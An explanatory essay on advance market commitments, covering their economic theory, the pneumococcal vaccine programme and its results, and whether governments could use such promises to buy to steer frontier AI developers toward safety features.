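# Advance market commitments as a way to steer private frontier AI development

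## What an advance market commitment is

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, open to any qualifying supplier, to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a stated standard. Economists developed the idea in the early 2000s for vaccines against diseases of poor countries. Governments and foundations have since tried it for pneumococcal vaccine, and a group of companies has tried it for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In principle, a government could make a similar promise to the companies that build the most capable AI models, guaranteeing to buy systems with certain capabilities or safety features. The companies would remain private and could accept or ignore the offer.

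### Useful products without paying customers

The standard example is a malaria vaccine. In the early 2000s, malaria, tuberculosis and the strains of HIV common in Africa killed about 5 million people a year. Yet the economist Michael Kremer pointed out in *On How to Improve World Health* (2004) that only 13 of the 1,233 drugs that reached the world market between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical diseases. Commercial firms had developed just four of those 13 to treat people. The science was difficult, but drug companies take on difficult science when they expect sales. They expected very little revenue here because most vaccines in poor countries sold for pennies per dose.

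Poverty explains only part of this. Governments are the main buyers of vaccines, and once a company has spent money on research that it cannot recover, they can use their power as buyers and regulators to push the price down towards the cost of manufacture. Economists call this hold-up. Companies expect it, so they avoid investing in vaccines. Vaccine research also benefits every country, so no single country has much reason to offer a better price on its own.

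Other products lack customers for other reasons, and *Market Shaping Resources*, from the Market Shaping Accelerator at the University of Chicago, lists many of them. Someone who buys low-carbon cement pays extra for a benefit that mostly goes to other people. If a company proves an idea can work, its rivals may copy it. People also tend to undervalue protection against events that may never happen, such as a pandemic.

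These causes apply to AI more readily than poverty does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory research on AI safety, because the costs are fixed and upfront, while much of the benefit goes to others. The paper presents this as a strong suspicion and does not measure it. It supports the view that these causes affect AI, but its proposed remedies are public grants and compulsory insurance, and it leaves open whether a promise to buy is the right remedy.

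### Paying for effort and paying for results

Sponsors who want a neglected product can pay for it in two broad ways. With push funding, such as a grant, they pay for research in advance, whatever the result. With pull funding, such as a prize or a purchase, they pay only for a result.

Kremer argued against relying on push funding alone because the sponsor knows too little about the research. Grant applicants have an incentive to make their prospects look good, and once funded they can shift to work that interests them more. His example is the malaria programme of the US Agency for International Development. In 1984 the agency announced a breakthrough and said a vaccine should be ready within five years. It spent $60 million, then discovered that some of the grant money had gone elsewhere and that the project director had taken kickbacks. Kremer granted that many push programmes succeed,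 and this example does not show how common such problems are.

With pull funding, the sponsor pays nothing if the research fails and doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed. The companies bear the technical risk, which makes sense where they know more about their chances than the sponsor does. But they also have to fund the research themselves, years before any reward, so advocates of AMCs have generally wanted them alongside grants. Medicines for rich countries are already funded this way. Public bodies pay for most of the basic research, and the prospect of sales draws companies into the expensive later stages.

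### The parts of the promise

Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster proposed the scheme in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. A year later, the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, published *Making Markets for Vaccines*, which included draft contract terms for the scheme and used malaria as the worked example. The report came from a working group of economists, lawyers and health specialists, and Owen Barder, Kremer and Ruth Levine were its lead authors.

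In that example, the sponsors (the governments or foundations that sign and pay) promise to support a price of $15 per treatment. The country receiving the vaccine pays $1 and the sponsors pay the other $14. The offer covers the first 200 million treatments, so the sponsors commit $2.8 billion and the companies' total revenue is $3 billion. The working group chose this total because it was close to what an average new medicine earned in rich countries. In return, a company that takes the subsidised price must keep supplying eligible countries afterwards at about $1, roughly the cost of production.

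The target specification is the written standard a product must meet before the buyer pays. The working group wanted it to describe results, such as how well a vaccine protects people, and to leave the method to the companies. An independent committee would judge whether a vaccine qualified. It could relax the standard for a vaccine that fell slightly short, but could raise it only in extreme circumstances, by a large majority and subject to court review. Without a rule like this, a company could spend ten years on a vaccine and then find that the sponsors had raised the standard.

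Any company could join by signing an open framework agreement, which imposed almost no obligations. A company that later produced a qualifying vaccine had the right to sign a second contract guaranteeing the price. The guarantee covered only sales to listed poor countries. The promise also needed an end date, so the working group suggested that after 20 years without a vaccine the sponsors could give ten years' notice and withdraw.

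Much of the design depends on the $1 co-payment. Sponsors guaranteed a price but not a quantity. If a vaccine passed every test and no country ordered it, the company earned nothing. If a better vaccine came along, countries could switch to it, and the remaining subsidy would go to its maker. The working group called this a market rather than a prize. A government buying AI systems for its own use would be both sponsor and customer, and would lose this check unless the offices that use the systems had to pay something from their own budgets.

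In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder distinguish two uses of the tool. For a technologically distant target, such as a malaria vaccine in 2004, the commitment has to draw companies into doing basic research. A technologically close target is already in late development, so the commitment mainly gets companies to build factories. In 2007, donors pledged $1.5 billion for the first AMC, which was for a close target, the pneumococcal vaccine.

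### How it differs from other ways of paying

Governments have several older instruments that serve part of the same purpose. The table shows how each would apply to the malaria vaccine, using invented quantities where the 2005 report gives none.

| Instrument | What it would mean for a malaria vaccine | Who can collect | What the company still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Sponsors top up the price to $15 for the first 200 million treatments of any vaccine that meets the standard | Any company that qualifies | Failed research, weak orders, a better rival |
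| Advance purchase agreement | A sponsor contracts with one company to buy 50 million treatments at $15 if regulators approve its vaccine | The named company | Failed research |
| Inducement prize | A sponsor pays $1 billion for the first vaccine to pass a set test | Usually the first to pass | Failed research, coming second |
| Patent | The state bars copies for a fixed term, and the owner charges what buyers will pay | The inventor | Failed research, customers who cannot pay |
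| Ordinary procurement contract | A health ministry buys a vaccine already on the market | The winning bidder | The whole cost of research, and hard bargaining afterwards |
| Price floor | A government guarantees sellers at least $15 for each treatment they sell | Any seller who finds a buyer | Failed research, few sales |

A patent grants an exclusive right to sell, which is worth little if the customers cannot pay. Nath (2005), in a review of *Strong Medicine*, noted that only about a tenth of the $70 billion the world spent each year on pharmaceutical research went to diseases affecting 90 percent of its population. An AMC leaves the patent in place and provides customers who can pay.

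A price floor is similar to the malaria design, which also guaranteed a price but not a sales volume. But the malaria design capped the number of subsidised treatments and required the company to charge a low price once the subsidy ran out. A price floor does neither, so the government's spending has no limit and buyers are not guaranteed a low price later.

### A promise to a single company

People most often confuse AMCs with advance purchase agreements. In *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a Pandemic*, Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022) distinguish the two by recipient, since an advance purchase agreement binds the buyer to an individual supplier, while an AMC is a commitment to potential suppliers as a group. An advance purchase agreement also usually fixes the volume, so the buyer must pay even if the need has passed.

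In January 2016 Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, signed an "Advance Purchase Commitment" with the drug company Merck for an Ebola vaccine. Gavi's *Agreement will help push vaccine towards regulatory approval* (2016) sets out the terms. Gavi provided $5 million towards development, on the understanding that Merck would apply for a licence by the end of 2017. Merck would also have 300,000 doses of the unlicensed vaccine available from May 2016, and Gavi could start buying a stockpile once the vaccine was approved.

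This agreement has much in common with an AMC. A sponsor stepped in where ordinary demand was weak and before the product was ready, and the later purchases depended on regulators' approval. But no other company could have claimed the money, and Gavi paid the $5 million before any result, which makes that payment push funding. Merck missed the date. *The Devil's in the Detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that Merck began its US application only in November 2018, and that Gavi could impose no penalty because it had already paid. Under an AMC, the delay would have cost the sponsor nothing, and a faster rival could have taken the sales. Still, the agreement was not a clear failure. European regulators gave the vaccine conditional approval in October 2019, five years after the first trials, whereas vaccines commonly take 10 to 15.

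A contract's label is a poor guide to which type of contract it is. *Advanced Purchase Commitments for a Malaria Vaccine* (Berndt, Glennerster and colleagues, 2005) used almost the same words as Gavi in the months when the working group, with several of the same people, was settling on "advance market commitment". The "COVAX AMC", which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, was a bundle of purchase agreements. Thornton and colleagues attribute the name partly to the donors, who knew the term from the pneumococcal vaccine and already had a budget line for it. Even the Center for Global Development allowed contracts with named suppliers for products in late development, and called those AMCs too.

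Some arrangements fall between an open offer and contracts with chosen companies. During the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, the UN children's agency, UNICEF, used $10 million of American money to offer a guarantee to the whole market for rapid tests, then signed separate agreements with a range of developers. Three tests from two manufacturers passed checks by outside laboratories, and UNICEF committed to buy about 1.2 million of them. If a company the sponsor did not pick cannot sell a qualifying product under such a guarantee, the sponsor has chosen its winner in advance and given up the main advantage of an open offer.

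Few companies could compete for an advance market commitment that required building a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in the world. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at roughly five. A slightly careless specification could narrow the field to one. More companies could compete if the commitment were for a safety property that outsiders can supply, such as better protection against model theft.

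### The argument for steering AI developers this way

AMCs already have a small place in discussions of AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them with tax credits and public procurement as incentives for private companies to develop measures that make society more resilient. In *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026), the Center for Global Development announced a year of consultations on how governments in low- and middle-income countries can buy better AI products and encourage companies to make them. Using guaranteed demand to steer frontier developers is more ambitious. The argument that it could work depends on six premises. Most are matters of degree, but a serious failure in any one would defeat the argument.

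1. The wanted thing lacks private demand. If developers would have built it anyway, the government pays for nothing new. Economists call the missing quality additionality: how much of an outcome would not have happened without the commitment.
2. The fund is large enough to change a developer's choices. Three billion dollars matched the sales of an average medicine, and a frontier developer may have far more valuable things to do with its staff and computers.
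3. A contract can specify the thing, and someone other than the seller can test for it. Vaccine trials count infections. Many properties that people want from AI have no measure as settled as that.
4. Paying for the thing does not worsen what the sponsor leaves unpaid. A developer might move people away from other safety work to meet the specification, or use the revenue to build more dangerous systems sooner.
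5. Developers believe the promise. They must spend first, and the government that signed may be out of office when the bill arrives.
6. Contract rights are enough without ownership. No contract covers everything, and the right to decide whatever it leaves open, known as residual control, normally belongs to the owner.

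## Why a promise to buy changes what firms invest in

A company may never start work if it expects hold-up, in which the buyer forces down the price after the company has spent the development money. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presented the first formal model of how an AMC deals with this problem.

### A price agreed too late

Suppose a product costs $200 million to develop and nothing to manufacture, and a government values it at $300 million. Developing it would create $100 million of value. But the two sides negotiate a price only after the product exists. The company has no other customer and the government has no other supplier, so they split the $300 million evenly. The company receives $150 million and loses $50 million. Because it expects this loss, it doesn't invest, and the government goes without a product it would have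 paid $220 million for.

Suppose the government signs a binding promise to pay $220 million before development starts. The company earns $20 million and the government gains $80 million. The promise has to be binding because, once the product exists, the government could save $70 million by breaking the contract and renegotiating. The company's $200 million cost has to include any profit it gives up by moving people and equipment from other work, which could be large for a frontier developer.

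Governments rarely know a company's true costs, and offering too little is usually a worse mistake than offering too much. Raising the promise from $220 million to $230 million costs the government $10 million, while a refusal loses it $80 million in net benefit. If the company is sure to accept the higher offer, that offer is better whenever the chance of the company refusing the lower one is more than one in eight. If the product were worth $3 billion, a chance of about 0.4 percent would be enough. Kremer and colleagues argue for this reason that sponsors should pay vaccine makers more than they expect the vaccine to cost.

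Development can also fail. If the chance of success is 0.8 and the government pays only for success, the promise must be at least $250 million, because 0.8 × 250 = 200. At a chance of 0.5 it must be $400 million, which is more than the product is worth. The government should not offer that much, because the company would spend $200 million to create $150 million of value on average. If development costs C, the product is worth V and the chance of success is p, the company needs at least C/p and the government will pay at most V. They can agree only if pV is at least C, which is also the condition for the project to be worth doing. In this example, the chance of success must be at least two-thirds. The calculation assumes that the company can afford a failure. A small firm that would go bankrupt after one failure will want a larger promise.

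The risk of hold-up in AI depends on who else would buy the product. A developer with a better coding model can sell it to many other customers, so a government has little power to force the price down. But if only a government would pay extra for some safety property, the developer is in much the same position as the vaccine maker.

### How much capacity a company builds

Kremer and colleagues' model extends this reasoning to the size of the factory. A donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single company. The company first spends money on research and capacity and then bargains with the donor over all future sales. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for a numerical example.

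| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Doses supplied per year, one per person | |
| Q | Capacity: the most doses the company can supply per year | |
| B(q) | Yearly health benefit to the country from q doses | |
| α | Weight the donor gives to that benefit, between 0 and 1 | |
| P(q) | The most the donor would pay for one more dose; equal to α times the extra benefit of that dose | $10 for the first dose, falling by $1 for every 50 million |
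| R | One-off cost of research | Zero for now |
| K | One-off cost of the capacity to make one dose a year | $60 |
| r | Interest rate | 5 percent |
| κ | Yearly cost of that capacity, r × K | $3 |
| c | Cost of producing one dose | $1 |
| β | The company's share of the gains in bargaining | One half |

If the donor owned the company, the donor would add capacity until the value of one more dose equaled its cost, including the factory, so that P(Q) = c + κ. With these numbers, the donor would stop at 300 million doses a year, when another dose was worth $4.

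An independent company pays the whole cost of the factory but receives only the share β of the gains from using it. It stops adding capacity when β × (P(Q) − c) = κ, that is, when P(Q) = c + κ/β. In the example that happens at $7, so the company builds capacity for only 150 million doses. One more dose would be worth $7 and cost $4 in total. But after the $1 production cost there is $6 to divide, and the company's half only just covers the $3 cost of capacity.

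The shortfall depends on how much of the gains a company can bargain to keep. A company that kept all of them would build the full 300 million, and one that kept only a third would build nothing.

### Why a fixed fund may add no capacity

With an AMC of the kind the 2005 working group proposed, the donor puts a fund F into an account that can be used only to pay a subsidy s on each dose until the money runs out. If F is $1.5 billion and s is $3.50, the fund covers about 429 million doses. Ignoring interest, it lasts just under three years at 150 million doses a year. If the company doubles its capacity, the fund lasts about 17 months, so the company receives the same total subsidy sooner.

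In the model, unspent money in the account earns interest at the same rate the company could earn elsewhere, so the company gains nothing from being paid sooner. If π(Q) is the present value of the company's profit from capacity Q without an AMC, the fund raises it to π(Q) + βF. The company keeps only the share β because the donor bargains some of the subsidy back through a lower price. Since βF is the same for any size of factory, the company still builds for 150 million doses.

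The exact zero depends on the assumption about interest. If the fund loses value over time, the company has some reason to collect quickly and builds a little more. Kremer and colleagues also get zero with several competing suppliers if costs meet a certain condition, though they acknowledge in their introduction that intense competition might help.

One remedy is to tie payment to capacity. The donor sets a target supply, q̂, and a company that commits to supply a share of the target can collect at most the same share of the fund. The pneumococcal pilot used this rule, with a target of 200 million doses a year and a fund of $1.5 billion. A company committing to 30 million doses a year could collect at most $225 million, and one committing to 60 million could collect up to $450 million. Profit becomes π(Q) + βFQ/q̂, which gives the company a reason to build more capacity.

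A forcing contract is even stricter and pays only if the company supplies a stated quantity. The next table applies the model's formulas to the invented numbers, using the best target and fund for the two designs that tie payment to supply. The last column shows the donor's yearly benefit after all its costs, including the fund.

| Design | Fund | Doses per year | Donor's net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
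| No commitment | None | 150 million | $563 million |
| Fixed fund with a subsidy per dose | $1.5 billion | 150 million | $525 million |
| Fund tied to committed supply | $4 billion | 200 million | $600 million |
| Forcing contract for 300 million doses | $4.5 billion | 300 million | $788 million |

The fixed fund leaves the donor worse off than no promise. The forcing contract produces the same capacity the donor would choose if it owned the company, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to steer private firms by contract. But this works because the contract in the model can specify the number of doses, which is all the donor cares about. The contract's fund is also just large enough that the company gains nothing by refusing, and a donor could set it that precisely only if it knew the company's costs.

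Paying for the factory directly would be simpler, but the company might take the money and then sell the building for another use, or build a poor one and abandon it. The contract therefore usually has to base payment on the number of doses.

Other contract terms also affect how much capacity a company builds. In the model, a company without a price cap holds back capacity to keep the price high. A cap removes that motive, provided the contract also obliges the company to supply. A guaranteed right to sell at the subsidised price can instead reduce investment. The donor knows the company will use this right even if their talks fail, so it can bargain harder over later sales. If the company has little bargaining power and the subsidy is temporary, it may build less than it would have with no AMC.

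If unspent money goes back to the donor, each dollar of subsidy still costs the donor a dollar when it bargains with the company, so the company is no better protected than before. Kremer and colleagues therefore assume the money is held in a locked account, and note that a right to sue over any diversion of it would serve the same purpose. A government department that could keep unspent money would have the same weak commitment.

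### Close and distant targets

The example so far has assumed that the research is already complete, which is nearly true for a technologically close target. For a distant target, the company also has to recover the research cost R. In the example, a company with no AMC expects lifetime profits of $2.25 billion before research costs. If the research costs $3 billion, the company won't begin. It needs another $750 million and keeps only half of any fund, so the fund must be $1.5 billion. The same fund, on the same terms, added no capacity when the vaccine was almost ready, but here it is just enough to get the vaccine developed.

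A company decides whether to do the research based on the total reward, but it decides how much capacity to build based on how much the reward grows with each extra dose. A crude fund can therefore motivate research on a distant target, though the company will still build too little capacity afterwards.

The company's information advantage over the sponsor also changes as a product develops. Early on, researchers understand their chances of success much better than the sponsor does. Later, the sponsor can learn from published trials whether the product works, but by then the company has settled its production process and knows its own costs, which the sponsor does not. The expert group that advised on the pneumococcal pilot, which included Kremer, Levin and Snyder, struggled to narrow the range of plausible production costs even after interviewing people in the industry.

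A sponsor that can't tell a cheap producer from an expensive one has two poor options. It can pay both enough to satisfy the expensive one, which gives the cheap one a windfall that critics will later attack. Or it can order fewer doses from the expensive producer, so that the cheap one gains less by pretending to be expensive. When a product is still far from being developed, neither side may know the production costs yet, so the company has no private cost information for the sponsor to pay for. Kremer and colleagues show that this saving can exceed the extra research funding, which makes such a product cheaper for the sponsor.

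An auction can reveal companies' costs when several of them are close to a product. *Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (Snyder, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) proposed one for the late stages of vaccine development. The sponsor announces the highest price it will pay each winner for each possible number of winners. The companies then state their costs, and the sponsor accepts as many as it can at the announced price. A company's stated cost determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to misstate it.

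For a distant target, the sponsor also has to write the standard years before anyone knows what the product will look like, so a useless product might meet it. In the example, a company could skip the research, deliver something that technically qualified and collect its half of the fund, $750 million. The sponsor might not refuse, because its money is locked in the account and it can recover a share only by agreeing to the sale and splitting the proceeds with the company.

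The co-payment guards against this. A country has no claim on the locked money, so it would turn down a useless vaccine even if its co-payment were only a few cents. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch". The co-payment matters less for a close target, where the sponsor can inspect the product before writing the standard and where charging for it may do nothing but delay its use. Many AI safety properties look like distant targets, because nobody yet knows how to write a test that a worthless product would be sure to fail.

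The sponsor must also decide whether to reward one company or several. Suppose two companies independently attempt the earlier product, which costs $200 million to develop and has a 0.8 chance of success, and they share the payment if both succeed. The sponsor then has to raise the total promise from $250 million to about $417 million before both will take part. One company is enough in this case, because the larger promise exceeds the product's value of $300 million and the second attempt raises the chance of getting the product only from 80 to 96 percent.

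COVID-19 vaccines were different because each candidate was likely to fail and a success was worth trillions of dollars. Snyder and colleagues simulated ten candidates, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The best programme in the simulation enrolled almost all of them and produced 2.9 successful vaccines on average. It paid each successful company $37.7 billion, so a company could expect $11.3 billion on average before knowing whether its vaccine would work. The most expensive of the ten candidates cost about $9 billion. The programme spent $110 billion on average and produced net benefits of $2.8 trillion.

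Having several suppliers protects the buyer if one factory stops production and creates price competition later. In *Strong Medicine*, Kremer and Glennerster nevertheless favored the first vaccine over later rivals and relied on a contract to keep its price low. Reserving money for later entrants reduces the reward for being first, and that reward matters most when nobody has a product yet. But a price agreement lasting decades may be hard to enforce.

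### When grants do better

In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part I* (2001), Kremer suggested that government-directed programmes may suit basic research, while a promise to buy has important advantages in the later, applied stages. Snyder and colleagues took the same view of late-stage vaccine work. But they assumed in their model that grants have weaknesses, so their simulations do not show that a promise to buy works better than grants.

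*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) compares grants with prizes. In its model, a researcher's success depends on the quality of the project, on spending that the funder can check, and on effort that the funder cannot see. If the funder could observe all three, a grant and a prize would work equally well. If only effort is hidden, the best contract pays the researcher the full value of a success and charges a fee to take part.

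Grants work better than prizes if the funder can see effort but doesn't know how good the project is. Suppose two projects each cost $100 million, one with a 0.8 chance of success and the other with a 0.5 chance. A prize must be $200 million to attract the weaker project. The stronger one then expects $160 million, $60 million more than it needed. A grant of $100 million, paid only for verified spending, gives neither a windfall. If the funder can see neither effort nor quality, researchers with the best prospects should always receive some payment for success, but a grant alone may be best for weaker projects. The grant can still encourage effort indirectly, since good equipment makes hard work more productive.

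This seems to conflict with Kremer's complaint that grant applicants exaggerate their prospects, but mostly because the assumptions differ. Rietzke and Chen assume that every project is worth funding to some degree and that grants cover only part of the cost, so a researcher who exaggerates a weak project's prospects has to pay some of its cost. A grant that covers the full cost doesn't discourage exaggeration in this way. For AI safety research, a government could probably check how much computing power a developer had used, but not how hard its best researchers had tried. The model would then support some payment for results, at least for the strongest projects, while still allowing for grants.

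A buyer can also reward an inventor with the contract to produce the invention. This is closer to an AMC than a cash prize is, but the inventor may not be the cheapest producer. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, studied a buyer that can observe neither research effort nor production costs. They found that the buyer should rely mainly on the production contract, favouring the inventor when the invention is valuable enough and putting the inventor at a disadvantage otherwise. The buyer should add cash only for the most valuable inventions.

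### Paying for failure

If a government promises to buy a product only if it works, the company bears the entire loss if it fails. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* (Manheim and Foster, 2021) proposes that the government take on most of that loss. Suppose a company needs six months to set up production, but its trial won't finish for a year. Normally it would wait for the result. Under the proposed scheme, the company gets the right to sell the factory and equipment to the government for about 90 percent of their cost, up to a limit set at the start, so it can build during the trial. If the vaccine works, the company sells it in the usual way and the government pays nothing under the guarantee.

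The company still loses 10 percent if it fails, which should discourage hopeless projects. Manheim and Foster suggested that the government could also shrink the refund each month, so that a company would stop as soon as it expected to fail, or charge a fee for the guarantee.

In the earlier example, the company had a 0.5 chance of success and needed a $400 million payment for success to justify spending $200 million. If the government guarantees it $180 million after a failure, it needs only $220 million for success. That is less than the product's value of $300 million, so the deal looks affordable. Yet the project still costs $200 million and creates only $150 million of value on average. The government now carries most of the risk, whereas a promise to pay only for success would have protected it by keeping the company out.

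The guarantee doesn't solve hold-up either. If the company expects to get $150 million from bargaining after a success, its average return is $165 million and it still won't invest. Manheim and Foster had in mind COVID-19 vaccines, which already had eager customers. A product without eager customers would also need a promise to buy, and Manheim and Foster note that the guarantee and the promise can be combined.

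They knew of no earlier programme like theirs, but *Advancing global health access through market shaping* describes a similar arrangement that Gavi has since made for a malaria vaccine. The World Health Organization was waiting for results from a pilot programme before issuing guidelines on the vaccine, and its maker, GSK, might have cut production in the meantime. Gavi agreed to pay GSK to keep making the active ingredient at full scale for up to three years. If the vaccination programme was approved, Gavi would receive the same amount as credit towards later purchases. MedAccess insured Gavi against the loss if the programme was not approved.

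## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and what it achieved

The pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when donors pledged money for the first AMC, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. A vaccine had been on the market since 2000, but it cost too much for poor countries and targeted the strains common in rich ones. Vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. The donors therefore needed factories large enough to supply poor countries more than they needed new science.

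### The terms of the offer

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the programme opened to companies in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* lists pledges of $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation. The World Bank held the donors' payments and recorded a matching liability, which kept the money separate from the donors' ordinary budgets.

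An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the target specification. UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, invited companies to compete for ten-year supply contracts. Each contract capped the long-run price, known as the tail price, at $3.50 a dose. In return, the company could collect a share of the fund equal to its share of the programme's target of 200 million doses a year.

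The offer covered 73 countries below an income limit. To join, a country had to be vaccinating at least 70 percent of its children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Countries with Gavi support paid at least $0.20 per dose, depending on their income, and Gavi paid the rest of the tail price.

### GSK's first contract

GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, GSK promised 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, starting in January 2012, which entitled it to $225 million from the fund.

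The fund paid this money by adding $3.50 to the tail price for each early dose. At that rate, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or roughly the first two years of the contract. The table shows the payments, assuming that GSK delivers all 300 million doses, the tail price stays at $3.50 and countries pay the minimum.

| | First 64 million doses | Remaining 236 million doses | Whole contract |
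|---|---|---|---|
| Price GSK receives per dose | $7.00 | $3.50 | $4.25 on average |
| Paid by the AMC fund | $225 million | Nothing | $225 million |
| Paid by countries | $13 million | $47 million | $60 million |
| Paid by Gavi's general budget | $212 million | $778 million | $990 million |
| GSK's revenue | $450 million | $825 million | $1,275 million |

The AMC fund supplies only 18 percent of GSK's revenue here, and the programme's actual spending was split in a similar way. Gavi spent $448 million on pneumococcal vaccine in 2019, and only $74 million of that came from the AMC fund, according to its *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. If companies had taken up the whole $1.5 billion at the capped price, the buyers would have paid them another $7 billion in tail prices over ten years. A government that copied this design for AI would need a purchasing budget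 several times larger than the fund it announced.

GSK still carried much of the risk of weak demand. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20 percent of the doses promised for the first year, 15 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third, a total of 13.5 million doses out of 90 million. If countries ordered less than expected, UNICEF could move deliveries to later years in the yearly contract amendments, which left the total unchanged. GSK also lowered its tail price to $3.05 starting in 2017, so it earned less on later doses than the table implies.

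### Five tenders in ten years

UNICEF held five tenders and signed eight contracts.

| Signed | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Tail price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
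| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

In each of the first four tenders, UNICEF bought less vaccine than it forecast countries would need. It wanted to leave room for new suppliers, who might then finish their vaccines sooner and offer lower prices. No new supplier qualified for almost ten years, but prices still fell slowly. Pfizer lowered its price to $3.40 in 2013 and $3.30 the year after, in exchange for a financial guarantee from Gavi covering 80 percent of its contracted doses through 2015. By 2019 Pfizer was charging $2.90 for vaccine in four-dose vials.

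UNICEF bought 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2012 and 164 million in 2016. Purchases then levelled off below the target of 200 million. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine. Coverage, meaning the share of infants in all 73 countries who received the full course, rose from 1 percent in 2010 to 48 percent in 2018. India, by far the most populous of these countries, held coverage down because it waited until 2017 to introduce the vaccine and then started in only a few states. In 2020 purchases fell 14 percent to 139 million doses (Precision Vaccinations, *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020*, 2021).

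In the early years, countries wanted more vaccine than the companies could supply. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has been the programme's most persistent critic. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) put the shortages at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. MSF blamed forecasts that were too low, and companies that built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. The theory predicts that companies will behave this way when a contract pays for a stated quantity.

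The evaluators who reviewed the whole programme for Gavi after it closed also found significant shortages in the first three or four years. But they judged the forecasts too optimistic, and thought this had reduced manufacturers' confidence in Gavi. The two accounts are compatible if the early forecasts were too low and the later ones too high.

The Serum Institute, a large Indian vaccine maker, won WHO approval for its vaccine in December 2019 and signed its contract on 2 June 2020. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reported that two days later the donors moved all the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines. The contracts had left $187.5 million of the original $1.5 billion unallocated. Devex's *Gavi launches tool to ensure equitable access to coronavirus vaccine* lists every original donor except Russia among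 those that put unused money into the new fund. The donors broke no promise to a company with a contract, and the AMC was due to end that December anyway. But UNICEF had held money back for a decade to attract newcomers, and the first newcomer had received 5 percent of the fund when the donors withdrew what was left.

### Supply and prices since 2020

The contracts cover 1.75 billion doses and run until 2029, so companies are still delivering under them. In UNICEF's *PCV vaccine prices* (2024), the highest tail price was $3.30 a dose. The price during the subsidised period remained $7.00 for every supplier, so a company with a lower tail price received a larger subsidy per dose, up to $5.00. At that rate, the Serum Institute would collect its $75 million on its first 15 million doses. Another Indian company, Biological E, may also become a supplier. The WHO approved its vaccine in 2025, according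 to the NITAG Resource Center's *PCV vaccines comparison*.

Countries may also need fewer doses. In September 2025 the WHO endorsed a two-dose schedule in place of the usual three for countries with high coverage and good disease monitoring, according to *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) by Secure PCV, a network of vaccine scientists. At the Serum Institute's 2020 price, that would cut the cost of vaccinating a child from $6 to $4. Secure PCV also warns that pressure on vaccine budgets is growing. Large gaps in coverage remain. Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) estimated that 90 percent coverage by 2030 would save another 120,000 children in 20 countries. Four of these, including China and Egypt, had not yet introduced the vaccine.

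### How many lives the vaccine saved

Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine's introduction with saving about 700,000 lives. Using a 2011 study, they put its cost at $83 per year of healthy life saved, which is very cheap by global health standards.

Newer evidence is less favourable. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) used each country's actual coverage and data from poorer countries that had already introduced the vaccine. These data suggested that vaccination takes longer to suppress the targeted strains than earlier models had assumed, and that it needs high coverage to have its full effect. The new model estimated that vaccination prevented 697,000 deaths, with a plausible range from 359,000 to just over a million.

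That number covers 112 countries and the years 2000 to 2030, so it is not equivalent to the earlier one, although the two look the same. About 517,000 of those deaths fall after 2019, which leaves roughly 180,000 for the two decades before. Chen and colleagues put the cost at 851 international dollars per year of healthy life. International dollars adjust for differences in local prices, and the study covers more countries than the AMC did, so the tenfold gap between the two costs is only a rough guide.

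### How much of this the AMC caused

These estimates measure the effects of the vaccine, not of the AMC, and Gavi might have bought much of the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the commitment by looking at rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against severe diarrhoea and which Gavi bought without an AMC over much the same years.

One comparison divides a vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide for each year after the vaccine first came into use anywhere. A ratio of one means Gavi countries have caught up with the world average. Pneumococcal vaccine reached that point almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests its makers expanded production more slowly.

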